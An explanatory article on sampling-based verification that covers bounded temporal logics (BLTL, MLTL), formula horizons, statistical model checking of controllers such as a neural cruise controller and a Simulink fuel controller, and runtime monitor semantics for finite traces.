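# Bounded temporal logic and trace monitors in sampling-based verification

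## What does sampling-based verification check?

Sampling-based verification checks a system by running it many times. An engineer states a requirement in a formal language, records what the system does in each run, has a program decide whether each recording meets the requirement, and infers from the verdicts how often the system fails. The best-known version is statistical model checking. Two of its pioneers, Younes and Simmons, explained in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* (2006) that nobody can guarantee the answer is correct, but the user can bound the probability that it is wrong. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues report in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that applications range from hardware to biology and cybersecurity.

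### A system, its controller and the trace of one run

Sampling-based verification checks systems that behave differently from run to run because some of their inputs are random, such as sensor noise, the time at which a part fails, or another driver's braking. In *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems*, Kim, Kim and Kim tested a car's fuel controller under sensor faults. Three sensors fail at random times, each fault lasts one second, and the controller has to keep fuel flowing to the engine throughout.

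In many newer systems the controller is a neural network. It reads the system's state and sets the control inputs, which change the state it reads next. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a small example, an adaptive cruise control, in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Ten times a second, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. It outputs an acceleration, which affects the distance it reads at the next step. Testing the network on its own leaves much of the system's behavior unchecked, because a slightly wrong output changes the next input, and the differences can accumulate.

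One run leaves a trace, the time-stamped record of the system's states. Take a neural cruise controller of this sort, simulated for eight seconds behind a car whose driver brakes at random. Of everything in the state, keep only the gap d to the car ahead, recorded once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap d (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 12 |

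The gap shrinks to 8 metres, widens, narrows again at second 6 and ends at 12 metres. Another run with a new random draw of the lead driver's braking would produce different gaps.

### Why simulate instead of proving?

A proof that no run can fail is better than sampling, where one exists. Such proofs usually come from reachability analysis. A tool starts from the set of all permitted initial states and computes, step by step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in. If that set never touches the unsafe region, no run can fail. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the initial gap is between 79 and 100 metres, the lead car suddenly slows, and the distance must stay above a safe minimum for five seconds. All four competing tools proved that it does, in about 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, though the fastest simplified the problem by letting the network act continuously.

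The computed sets are always somewhat too large, and the excess can grow at every pass through the loop. Sasaki and colleagues report that on a spacecraft-docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable while the set that one tool computed exploded, and that the benchmark remains unsolved. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for this style of proof at hundreds of neurons and treats direct verification of planners with millions of neurons as intractable. The methods are improving, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, who contribute one of the improvements in *Closing the Loop* (2026), still call scalability the central obstacle. According to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), industry widely uses sampling because it scales, even though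 this gives up the formal guarantee.

Besides the problem of size, a proof needs an explicit model that the tool can analyse, and Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, point out that modern AI systems often lack one. Proof is harder still when the system behaves randomly, because the goal is then to find a probability. Agha and Palmskog (2018), in *A survey of statistical model checking*, regard analytical reasoning about complex stochastic systems as generally infeasible. Sampling only requires that someone can run the system and record what happens. It also works without a simulator. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) applies the method to repeated executions of computer systems, including cases where deriving a probabilistic model is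 infeasible.

### The loop

Statistical model checking repeats a short procedure, here for a requirement φ:

1. Draw a trace by running the system with fresh random inputs, independently of all earlier runs.
2. Check whether the trace satisfies φ.
3. Record 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Go back to step 1 until there is enough evidence, then infer p, the probability that a random trace satisfies φ.

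If x of n traces yield a 1, the obvious estimate of p is x/n. A statistical test on these results gives either an interval that very probably contains p or a decision on whether p is above a chosen threshold. Budde and colleagues warn that many tools use tests that err more often than stated.

Sampling-based verification doesn't depend on how the controller works internally. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a variant, deep statistical model checking, in which a neural network picks each action while the rest of the model runs in simulation. Pomalapally and colleagues used the basic method as their baseline for a neural driving controller, with 1,000 simulated drives for each route. One requirement was that the car not stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps. The same controller met it in 67.5% of drives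 on a straight road followed by an intersection, but in only 38.2% on a longer route with two curves and two intersections. The probability p of meeting a requirement therefore depends on both the controller and the driving conditions, and an estimate from one set of roads doesn't carry over to another.

The loop has two requirements, which *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) explains. The first is a well-defined probability distribution over traces, from which the runs are fair and independent draws. This requirement is easy to violate without noticing. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark from the 2026 competition, a pilot is told to climb or descend and may then choose any of several accelerations, but the benchmark assigns no probabilities to those choices. For the same initial descent rate,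 two of the tools proved the encounter safe when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation when the pilot always picks the worst. The probability of a near-collision is therefore undefined until somebody decides how likely each choice is, and its value depends on that decision.

The check in step 2 must also end every time. An eight-second recording can't show that a car will never collide, so the requirements in this method have time bounds.

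### Writing requirements as formulas

The smallest piece of a requirement is an atomic predicate, a condition on the state at one moment, such as d ≥ 5. In the logic that Zuliani and colleagues use, an atomic predicate compares one state variable with one constant using ≥, ≤ or =. The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine predicates. For example, "the gap is below 10" is written ¬(d ≥ 10). An implication a → b abbreviates "not a, or b", so it is true whenever a is false.

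Temporal operators extend a condition over time:

- **Always**, G[0,t] φ: φ holds at every moment from now until t seconds from now.
- **Eventually**, F[0,t] φ: φ holds at some moment in that interval.
- **Until**, φ₁ U[0,t] φ₂: φ₂ holds at some moment in that interval, and φ₁ holds at every moment before it.

Only "until" is necessary. F[0,t] φ is the same as true U[0,t] φ, and G[0,t] φ is the same as ¬F[0,t] ¬φ, because a condition always holds if its opposite never does.

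The intervals count from the moment the operator is evaluated, which need not be the start of the trace. For example, (d ≥ 8) U[0,2] (d ≥ 10) is true at second 2 of the cruise-controller trace. The gap is 9 metres at second 2 and 8 at second 3, both at least 8, and it reaches 10 metres again at second 4, which is within two seconds. The formula is also true at second 0, because the gap already exceeds 10 metres.

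This way of counting makes nested operators useful. Kim and colleagues required their fuel controller to satisfy ¬F[0,100] G[0,1] (fuel rate = 0). G[0,1] means that the fuel rate is zero for a full second, F[0,100] means that such a second begins at some point within 100 seconds, and the negation forbids this. The fuel rate may therefore reach zero momentarily, but not for a full second, which would stop the engine.

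Two requirements for the cruise controller show the same machinery at a size where one can do the checking by hand.

**Requirement A** is G[0,8](d ≥ 5), which means the gap must be at least 5 metres for all eight seconds. The smallest reading is 8 metres, at second 3, so the trace satisfies A.

**Requirement B** is G[0,6](d < 10 → F[0,2] d ≥ 10): whenever the gap falls below 10 metres, it is back to 10 or more within two seconds. The outer operator stops at second 6 because a dip at that moment already needs the readings up to second 8. At seconds 0, 1, 4 and 5 the gap is at least 10, so the implication is true without further work. Three moments remain:

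| Second | Gap (m) | Next two readings (m) | First reading of at least 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8, 11 | second 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 11, 13 | second 4 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 10.5, 12 | second 7 |

The trace also satisfies B, but the recovery from the dip at second 2 comes at the last permitted moment. If the reading at second 4 had been 9.9 instead of 11, B would have failed without affecting A.

Dropping the condition "d < 10" makes B quicker to check without changing its meaning. The interval [0,2] includes the present moment, so if the gap is at least 10 now, F[0,2] (d ≥ 10) is already true. B is therefore equivalent to G[0,6] F[0,2] (d ≥ 10), which means that at least one of any three consecutive readings is 10 or more. People write the longer form because it matches how they think about the requirement.

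### One run and the whole system

A and B are properties of a trace, so each is true or false of a given recording. "No collision" is also a property of a trace when it means that no collision occurred in this run. "No collision with probability at least 0.999" is a claim about the system, so it cannot be true or false of a single recording. Zuliani and colleagues distinguish the two in their notation, where φ is a formula about one trace and P≥θ(φ) means that the system produces traces satisfying φ with probability at least θ.

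Suppose one simulated run of the cruise controller ends in a collision. That run violates "no collision", which disproves the claim that no run ever ends in a collision. The claim that a run avoids collision with probability at least 0.999 could still be true, because it allows an average of one collision per thousand runs. A system that meets this threshold exactly would show at least one collision in 1,000 independent runs about 63% of the time.

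Observing no collisions doesn't prove the claim either. If the true probability of avoiding a collision were 0.998, the system would fail twice as often as the claim permits, yet it would still complete 1,000 runs without a collision about one time in seven. The verdict depends on the number of violations relative to the number of runs.

Whether the fuel controller passes can depend on the probability threshold. Under the most frequent faults, with one of the statistical tests they compared, Kim and colleagues accepted the claim that the controller meets its requirement with probability at least 0.7 but rejected the claim that it does so with probability at least 0.9. Both claims used the same formula for the individual trace.

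The eight-second trace of the cruise controller therefore adds 1 to the count for A and 1 to the count for B. A run in which the gap shrank to 5.01 metres would also add 1 to the count for A, although most engineers would want to know about it. Signal temporal logic keeps that information by giving each trace a number, called its robustness, instead of only a verdict.

The name "robustness" is unfortunate because neural network researchers already use it for a network's resistance to small changes in its input. Their standard worry is the adversarial example, an image with a barely perceptible change that makes a trained network misclassify it. When Sasaki and colleagues label one controller in a navigation benchmark "robust", they mean that its training accounted for uncertainty in the states it receives. In temporal logic, robustness is defined for a trace and a formula, whether or not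 a network is involved. A cruise controller that follows 3 metres behind the next car despite any small disturbances to its sensor readings is robust in the neural-network sense, but every trace it produces has negative robustness for requirement A.

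## Why must a property have a time bound, and how long must each run be?

Without its time limit, requirement A becomes G(d ≥ 5), "the gap is never below 5 metres". This is a formula of ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL operators carry no time intervals. They constrain the order of events but not the time between them, and the classical version of the logic applies to infinite traces, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains. A simulation eventually stops, so it produces only a finite trace.

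A finite recording can refute G(d ≥ 5), because a single reading of 4 metres violates it regardless of what happens later. It can't confirm the formula, because the gap might fall below 5 metres after the recording ends. The reverse is true of F(arrived), "the car eventually arrives". A recording that includes the arrival confirms it, but no finite recording can refute it, because the car might arrive after the recording ends.

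A finite recording can neither confirm nor refute some requirements. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". Even if every request so far has received its grant, a later one might not, and a request that is still waiting might receive its grant after the recording ends.

G(request → F[0,5] grant) puts a bound on the grant, so it fails as soon as five time units pass after a request without a grant, and a finite recording can refute it. A finite recording can't confirm it, because the outer "always" has no end. Amara and colleagues prove a general rule for temporal logic with time intervals. A monitor can detect every violation after finite time if every until operator without a finite bound sits under an odd number of negations, and every satisfaction if every such operator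 sits under an even number. "Always" abbreviates ¬(true U ¬…), so its until sits under one negation and a monitor can detect only violations. Statistical model checking needs a 1 or a 0 from every run, and a formula in which every until has a finite bound meets both conditions.

If a property has no time bound and every run that hasn't failed yet counts as a success, the time at which the simulations stop becomes an unstated bound. Stopping at 8 seconds gives an estimate for G[0,8](d ≥ 5), and stopping at 60 seconds gives an estimate for G[0,60](d ≥ 5). The second property is at most as probable as the first and may be much less probable.

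### Bounded linear temporal logic

Zuliani and colleagues write it down in bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL), where every temporal operator has a finite bound. The grammar lists the permitted formulas:

φ ::= y ~ v | (φ₁ ∨ φ₂) | (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) | ¬φ₁ | (φ₁ U[0,t] φ₂)

The first option is an atomic predicate, in which ~ stands for the comparison sign, as in d ≥ 5. The others build larger formulas from smaller ones. The bound t is a non-negative rational number, so it can be 5.3 seconds but not infinity. F and G are abbreviations built from U, as before.

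To say when a formula is true, write the trace as a sequence of pairs (s₀, t₀), (s₁, t₁), and so on, where sᵢ is the state at step i and tᵢ is how long the system stays there before step i+1. In the cruise-controller table every duration is one second. In general the durations vary, and some are zero: when a controller switches from cruising to emergency braking, the state changes while the clock stands still. The time that passes between step k and step k+i is

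T(k,i) = tₖ + tₖ₊₁ + … + tₖ₊ᵢ₋₁, with T(k,0) = 0.

An atomic predicate is true at step k if the state sₖ satisfies the comparison, and "not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings. The formula φ₁ U[0,t] φ₂ is true at step k if there is some i ≥ 0 such that

- (a) T(k,i) ≤ t,
- (b) φ₂ is true at step k+i, and
- (c) φ₁ is true at step k+j for every j from 0 up to i−1.

Formally, the trace goes on forever. A simulation that reaches a final state fits the definition if that state simply repeats.

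BLTL is a subset of metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990. In MTL, the interval on an until operator may begin later than the present, be a single instant or extend to infinity. Zuliani and colleagues obtain BLTL by starting every interval at 0 and forbidding infinite ones. BLTL therefore can't directly express "between 3 and 5 seconds from now". A clock τ in the state that counts from the start of the run provides a partial workaround. F[0,5](τ ≥ 3 ∧ arrived), evaluated at the start, means that the car arrives between seconds 3 and 5. This doesn't work inside another temporal operator, because τ still counts from the start of the run.

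*Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "BLTL" for a different logic, which bounds the trace as a whole and has no intervals on the individual operators.

### The horizon

Suppose a recording is two seconds long, φ₁ has held throughout and φ₂ hasn't happened yet. The recording doesn't settle φ₁ U[0,5.3] φ₂. How long would it have to be? The answer is the formula's horizon, which Zuliani and colleagues call the sampling bound. One can read it off the formula with four rules, writing h(φ) for the horizon of φ:

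- h(y ~ v) = 0
- h(¬φ) = h(φ)
- h(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = h(φ₁ ∨ φ₂) = the larger of h(φ₁) and h(φ₂)
- h(φ₁ U[0,t] φ₂) = t + the larger of h(φ₁) and h(φ₂)

Since F and G abbreviate formulas with until, each adds its bound to the horizon of the formula that follows it. Requirement A, G[0,8](d ≥ 5), has horizon 8 + 0 = 8. In requirement B, G[0,6](d < 10 → F[0,2] d ≥ 10), the inner "eventually" has horizon 2, the implication has horizon 2 (the larger of 0 and 2), and the outer "always" adds 6, for a total of 8. Eight seconds of recording are therefore enough for both requirements.

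The fuel-control formula ¬F[0,100] G[0,1] (fuel rate = 0) has a horizon of 100 + 1 = 101 seconds. A 100-second simulation would be too short, because the fuel could stop at 99.5 seconds and the simulation would end too early to show whether it stayed off for a full second.

The rules depend only on how the formula is written. The formula F[0,100](d ≥ 5 ∨ ¬(d ≥ 5)) is true of every trace, so no recording is needed to decide it, but its horizon is 100. The horizon is a length that always suffices, though a monitor can often decide earlier. For instance, if the gap is 4 metres at second 3, requirement A is already false.

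### Why that length is enough

The horizon's guarantee comes from a lemma about pairs of traces. Two traces agree for h seconds from step k if they have the same state and duration at every step that begins at most h seconds after step k.

**Lemma.** If two traces agree for h(φ) seconds from step k, then φ has the same truth value at step k of both.

Events after the horizon cannot change the verdict. Zuliani and colleagues prove this by induction on the structure of the formula. They show that it holds for atomic predicates, and then that it holds for any larger formula if it holds for that formula's parts.

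An atomic predicate depends only on the state at step k, which the traces share. For ¬φ₁, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ and φ₁ ∨ φ₂, no part has a longer horizon than the whole formula. The traces therefore agree for long enough that each part has the same verdict on all of them, and so does the whole formula.

The until case takes more work. Let H = t + the larger of h(φ₁) and h(φ₂), and suppose that the traces σ and σ′ agree for H seconds from step k. Suppose also that φ₁ U[0,t] φ₂ is true at step k of σ. Then some i satisfies conditions (a), (b) and (c) in σ, and the same i satisfies them in σ′:

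- **(a)** Steps k to k+i all begin within t seconds of step k, and t ≤ H, so the durations between them are the same in σ′. T(k,i) is therefore the same in both traces and is at most t.
- **(b)** By the induction assumption, φ₂ has the same truth value at step k+i of both traces if the traces agree for h(φ₂) seconds from there. Take any step k+i+m that begins within h(φ₂) seconds of step k+i. Counted from step k, it begins after T(k,i+m) = T(k,i) + T(k+i,m) ≤ t + h(φ₂) ≤ H seconds. The traces share that step, so φ₂ is true at step k+i of σ′.
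- **(c)** For j < i, step k+j begins no later than step k+i, hence within t seconds of step k. Every step within h(φ₁) seconds of it begins at most t + h(φ₁) ≤ H seconds after step k. The traces share all of these steps, so φ₁ is true at step k+j of σ′.

So the until formula is true at step k of σ′. Exchanging σ and σ′ gives the converse, which completes the proof.

As the calculation in (b) shows, the horizon adds bounds instead of taking the largest one because the outer operator can delay the start of the inner formula by up to t seconds, and the inner formula then needs its own horizon.

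A simulator can therefore stop once simulated time has passed the horizon. It shouldn't stop when it first reaches the horizon, because instantaneous switches can put several states at exactly second 8, and all of them count. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) uses the same recursion for operators with intervals [a,b], adding b each time, and treats an outcome as complete only at the first event whose time stamp exceeds the horizon.

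### Time has to keep moving

The lemma limits the simulated time needed for a verdict, but a simulator might still need infinitely many steps to cover that time. Suppose a simulated ball's first bounce takes one second and each later bounce takes half as long as the one before. The total duration, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 2 seconds, so a simulator that computes one bounce per step never gets past second 2 and never reaches a verdict on a requirement with a horizon of 8 seconds. A controller can cause the same problem if two of its rules keep undoing each other, so that it switches between braking and coasting forever without any simulated time passing.

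A Zeno trace has infinitely many steps in a finite time. Zuliani and colleagues exclude such traces by requiring that the sum of the durations grow without limit. Every trace then passes the horizon after finitely many steps, so the check in step 2 of the sampling loop always ends. Lanotte imposes the same condition. Amara and colleagues can define their logic without it but need it for their results on monitoring.

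In practice, an engineer can't see that a run is infinite, only that it has used, say, a million steps and reached only second 3. Zuliani and colleagues warn that discarding such a run and drawing another may bias the result. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs stall in this way, and that 19 of the remaining 950 violate the requirement. Discarding the stalled runs gives a failure rate of 2%, but that rate describes only the runs that are easy to simulate. Rapid switching may well occur exactly where the controller is close to a limit, so the stalled runs could fail more often. If half of them would have ended in a violation, the true rate in this sample is 44 in 1,000, or 4.4%.

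It is safer to keep the 50 stalled runs and calculate the failure rate twice, counting them all as passes (1.9%) and then all as failures (6.9%). This range is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty the stalled runs leave, and the engineer can use it to decide whether the model is worth repairing.

### The fuel controller under random faults

Zuliani and colleagues applied this to a fuel controller for a gasoline engine, using a demonstration model that comes with the simulation software Simulink. The controller is designed to keep the ratio of air to fuel close to 14.6. If one sensor fails, it compensates by running the engine on more fuel. If two or more fail at once, it shuts the engine down because it can no longer control the ratio reliably. The control logic has 24 discrete locations, and the physical part consists of several nonlinear equations and a differential equation.

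The only randomness comes from one-second faults in the oxygen, speed and pressure sensors, similar to those in the test by Kim and colleagues. Each sensor fails according to its own Poisson process, so faults arrive independently at a constant average rate. The driver's throttle follows a fixed pattern. The probability of satisfying the fuel formula is therefore well defined once the three fault rates are set.

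They asked two kinds of question. The first was whether p, the probability of satisfying the formula, is above a threshold of 0.9 or 0.99. After every run they computed a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results so far if p is above the threshold, divided by their probability if p is below it. They stopped when this ratio rose above 1,000 or fell below 1/1,000. This keeps the probability of a wrong decision below 0.001, but only on average over the values of p that the prior allows. Errors can be more frequent when p is very close to the threshold.

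The second question was how large p is. Here they kept sampling until an interval of fixed width contained p with 99% probability, given the results and a prior that treats all values of p alike. The table gives the decisions, the estimates and the number of runs behind each:

| Mean seconds between faults (oxygen, speed, pressure) | Is p above 0.9? | Is p above 0.99? | Estimate of p, ±0.05 | Estimate of p, ±0.01 |
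|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | no (8 runs) | no (2 runs) | 0.3569 (606 runs) | 0.3558 (15,205 runs) |
| 10, 8, 9 | no (710) | no (8) | 0.8785 (286) | 0.8528 (8,331) |
| 20, 10, 20 | yes (44) | no (1,626) | 0.9561 (112) | 0.9840 (1,121) |
| 30, 30, 30 | yes (44) | yes (239) | 0.9778 (43) | 0.9956 (227) |

A decision takes few runs when p is far from the threshold. With the most frequent faults, the test rejected 0.99 after two runs, both failures. The longest decision took 1,626 runs because p was about 0.98, close to the threshold of 0.99. It took 3,995 seconds on a desktop computer. The statistics took about one second of that, and simulation took nearly all the rest, roughly 2.5 seconds per run.

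An estimate, by contrast, needs the fewest runs when p is close to 0 or 1, where the results vary little. But a standard method based on the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound fixes the number of runs in advance and has to allow for the worst case, so it needs 922 runs for the wider interval and 23,026 for the narrower one, whatever p is.

With this prior, the estimate after x successes in n runs is (x+1)/(n+2). If no run fails, this gives 44/45 = 0.9778 for 43 runs and 228/229 = 0.9956 for 227 runs. These match the values in the last row exactly, so none of those runs violated the formula. The second estimate is higher only because there were more runs. The 227 runs support the interval from 0.98 to 1, which includes controllers of very different quality.

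### From 100 seconds to 1,000 hours

The fuel-control results cover the first 101 seconds of driving, but a car owner wants to know about years of driving. The simplest way to extrapolate is to divide a long drive into 100-second windows. If each window fails independently with probability q, then all n windows pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

Let q be 0.0001, so that only one run in 10,000 fails. A few years of ordinary driving, about 1,000 hours, is 3.6 million seconds, or 36,000 windows of 100 seconds each. The probability that all of them pass is 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03, so a system that rarely fails in a single run has a probability of about 0.97 of failing at least once in that time.

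For the fuel controller with the rarest faults, the interval from 0.98 to 1 means that q could be anything up to 0.02. The probability of a failure in one hour, which has 36 windows, could then be anywhere from 0 to about 52%.

Conversely, to keep the probability of failure over 1,000 hours below 1%, q must be below about 0.00000028. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence requires almost 11 million runs without a failure. Run one after another at 2.5 seconds each, they would take about ten months.

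All of these figures assume that windows are independent and alike, which can be badly wrong. Suppose that one car in 10,000 has a defective part that makes every window fail, and that the other cars never fail. A random window of a random car still fails with probability 0.0001, but the probability that a random car fails within 1,000 hours is also 0.0001, not 0.97. At the other extreme, the windows could depend on each other so that exactly one in each block of 10,000 fails, which would make failure within 1,000 hours certain. If only q is known, the probability of failure within 1,000 hours can therefore be anywhere between 0.0001 and 1.

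Real systems depart from the assumption in several ways. Simulated runs usually begin in the same fresh state, but the second window of a real drive begins in the state where the first one ended, perhaps with a hot engine or a faulty sensor. Some causes of failure, such as fog or a worn brake, last through many windows, so failures come in clusters. The windows also overlap slightly, because a new window for the fuel formula starts every 100 seconds but needs 101 seconds of recording. Cutting the drive into separate 100-second recordings would miss a fuel stop that straddles a cut.

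Conditions may also change permanently. Lanotte considers hospital monitors that check whether a low-oxygen alert leads to a documented intervention in time. When the ward's patients, staffing or sensors change, the delays may change too. Lanotte's statistical guarantee covers only the samples already collected, and extending it to future operation requires a separate assumption of stability. The same is true of any estimate from simulation, however many runs it uses.

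A more direct solution is to write the longer bound into the formula and simulate for that long. G[0,3600000](d ≥ 5) is a valid BLTL formula, and a run of that length carries heat, wear and faults over from one minute to the next, as far as the model includes them. However, each run takes 36,000 times as long as a 100-second run. There are also statistical methods for properties without a bound, but they require more information about the system.

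### Mission-time linear temporal logic

Choosing the bound is easier when the operation has a known length, as is common in aerospace. Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, mention a drone whose battery lasts half an hour. Requirements with no other stated duration apply for that half hour, so there is no need to extrapolate beyond it. Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) is a bounded variant of MTL for missions of known length.

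In MLTL a trace is a finite list of states, one time unit apart. The unit can be a second, a clock tick or anything else that suits the system. Every temporal operator has an interval [a,b] with whole-number ends, which may start later than 0. Atoms are either true or false, so another program must first use the measured gap to determine whether "d ≥ 5" is true. Requirements A and B can then be used as MLTL formulas without changes. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes MLTL as equivalent to a fragment of signal temporal logic with discrete time and true-or-false signals.

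Until has a slightly different meaning in MLTL than in MTL when its interval starts later than 0. MTL requires φ₁ to hold from the present until φ₂ happens, while MLTL requires it only from the start of the interval. For example, (d < 10) U[2,4] (d ≥ 10) is true in MLTL at second 0 of the cruise-controller trace, because the gap is 9 metres at second 2, 8 at second 3 and 11 at second 4. It is false in MTL because the gap is 14 metres at second 0. Li and colleagues consider the MLTL version easier for people who write requirements. Each version can express the other, but copying a formula from one tool to another without translating it may change the requirement being checked.

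MLTL also defines a verdict for traces that are too short, but such verdicts are unreliable. In an example from Kosaian and colleagues, F[0,2] p is false on a trace of two states if p is false in both, but it becomes true if p holds in a third state. Their counterpart of the horizon, the computation length, counts states instead of elapsed time, so it is 3 for this formula and 9 for requirements A and B. The table has 9 readings.

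Published definitions disagree about traces shorter than that length. For example, on a trace with a single state, where p is true, the formula G[0,2] p is false by the definition of Kosaian and colleagues, because p doesn't hold in the missing states. *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic*, from the documentation of R2U2, a monitoring tool for aerospace systems, gives a definition that skips missing states, so the formula is true. The two definitions agree once the trace has three states.

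Forgetting the horizon has also caused mistakes in proofs. Kosaian and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a mathematical argument, to verify a published method that evaluates MLTL formulas by rewriting them one state at a time. Their proof that the method is correct takes about a thousand lines, compared with six in the original paper. They found that the theorem needs an assumption the paper had left out, that the trace is at least as long as the computation length.

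A NASA team chose MLTL for the software that was to manage Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon, and combined it with sampling. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) checked Gateway's timelines, the sequences of tasks the station would carry out without a crew. Model checking would have covered every possible execution, but the timelines branch so much that the number of states can become too large to check. The test facility for the flight software reproduced the real system very closely but ran only slightly faster than real time. The team therefore simulated only the events of each timeline and added a small number of runs with the real software.

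For each run, the simulator draws start times, task durations, resource use and command failures from probability distributions. R2U2 then checks the run against requirements in MLTL, and a realistic timeline produces thousands of verdicts. The simulator records events at irregular times, but R2U2 requires one state per time unit, so the tool's developers wrote a conversion between the two and proved it correct. Engineers can also add rare corner cases to a distribution and assign them small probabilities. This helps to find faults, but the resulting failure rate is only as realistic as the assigned probabilities. Dabney and colleagues consider the approach viable. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reported in March that NASA has since paused the station indefinitely.

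Sampling can't distinguish between systems if a badly written requirement is true of every trace or of none, because the estimate will be near 1 or near 0 for all of them. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking that each requirement is satisfied by some trace and violated by another, and that a single trace can satisfy all the requirements together. They prove that deciding whether any trace satisfies an MLTL formula is NEXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the work grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. Part of the reason is that a bound of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but covers a million steps. If all intervals start at 0, as in BLTL, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier.

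Practical tools do better than the worst case. The standard tests include 63 requirements adapted from NASA and Boeing projects, and *STLSat* (2026) still uses them in its evaluation. The method in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* was far faster than an earlier one on randomly generated formulas with long intervals, but slower on some of the NASA and Boeing requirements, which contain more plain logic and less timing.

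Long bounds also burden the monitor, which may have to store what happened over the whole interval, often on a small onboard computer. *Scalable MLTL Runtime Monitoring and Satisfiability via Bit-Vector Encoding* (Johannsen, Jones and colleagues, 2025) packs true-or-false values into strings of bits, which a processor can handle many at a time. *Shrinking Mission-time LTL Runtime Monitors with Equality Saturation* (Johannsen and Rozier, 2026) explores many equivalent ways of writing a formula at once to find one with a smaller monitor.

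## How is a formula turned into a monitor that says true or false?

A monitor is a program that reads a trace and returns whether it satisfies a formula. For requirement A, the monitor needs one comparison per reading. It returns false at the first gap below 5 metres, and true if eight seconds pass without one. For requirement B, it also needs memory, because a dip below 10 metres violates the requirement only if the next two readings are also below 10. Writing monitors by hand gets harder with every nested operator, so engineers generate them from the formula.

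### Good and bad prefixes

A prefix is the part of a trace recorded up to some moment. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) call a prefix bad if every continuation violates the formula, and good if every continuation satisfies it. For requirement A, a prefix becomes bad at the first reading below 5 metres and good once it covers the eight seconds without such a reading. Extending a bad or good prefix never changes its status, so a verdict based on either is final.

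With a bounded formula, every trace has a good or a bad prefix by the time it passes the horizon. Without bounds, which traces have such a prefix depends on the formula. G(d ≥ 5) is a safety property, meaning every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. F(arrived) is a co-safety property, meaning every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix.

### Reading a formula on an unfinished trace

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart add a third monitor verdict for prefixes that are neither good nor bad. Their logic, LTL3, has the same formulas as LTL, but each formula evaluates to true on a good prefix, false on a bad one, and "inconclusive" (written ?) on all others.

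In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi treat the recording as the complete trace, so "always" means "up to the last state" and "eventually" means "no later than the last state". This suits a plan or business process that ends.

*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, defines three views of whether a formula is true on a recording that stops too soon, such as a hardware simulation that ends before the circuit has responded. In the weak view, a formula is true unless something has already gone wrong. This suits a monitor that looks for errors during a test whose length it doesn't control. In the strong view, a formula is true only if everything needed to establish it has already happened, which suits a test meant to run until it has confirmed the correct output. The neutral view agrees with the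 finite-trace reading.

The verdicts differ even on simple requirements:

| Formula | Recording so far | LTL3 | Finite trace | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | always safe | ? | true | true | false |
| G safe | one unsafe state | false | false | false | false |
| F arrived | no arrival | ? | false | true | false |
| F arrived | arrival | true | true | true | true |
| G(request → F grant) | every request granted | ? | true | true | false |
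| G(request → F grant) | one request waiting | ? | false | true | false |

The last formula has no good or bad prefixes, because later requests and grants can always make it either true or false. LTL3 therefore returns ? on every recording.

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if none of its extensions is good or bad, and a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Many formulas fail this test. When Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real specifications, the monitor could only ever return ? for 43 of them (44 according to a later passage).

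All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some other properties. An example from Bauer and colleagues, translated to driving, is ((cruising ∨ braking) U parked) ∨ G cruising. A car that cruises forever satisfies this formula and a car that brakes forever violates it, yet the monitor returns ? forever in both cases. The formula is still monitorable because a verdict always remains possible. Parking would make it true, and a moment in which the car is neither cruising, braking nor parked would make it false. If a monitor for a safety property never reports a violation, the property holds, but the same inference fails for this formula.

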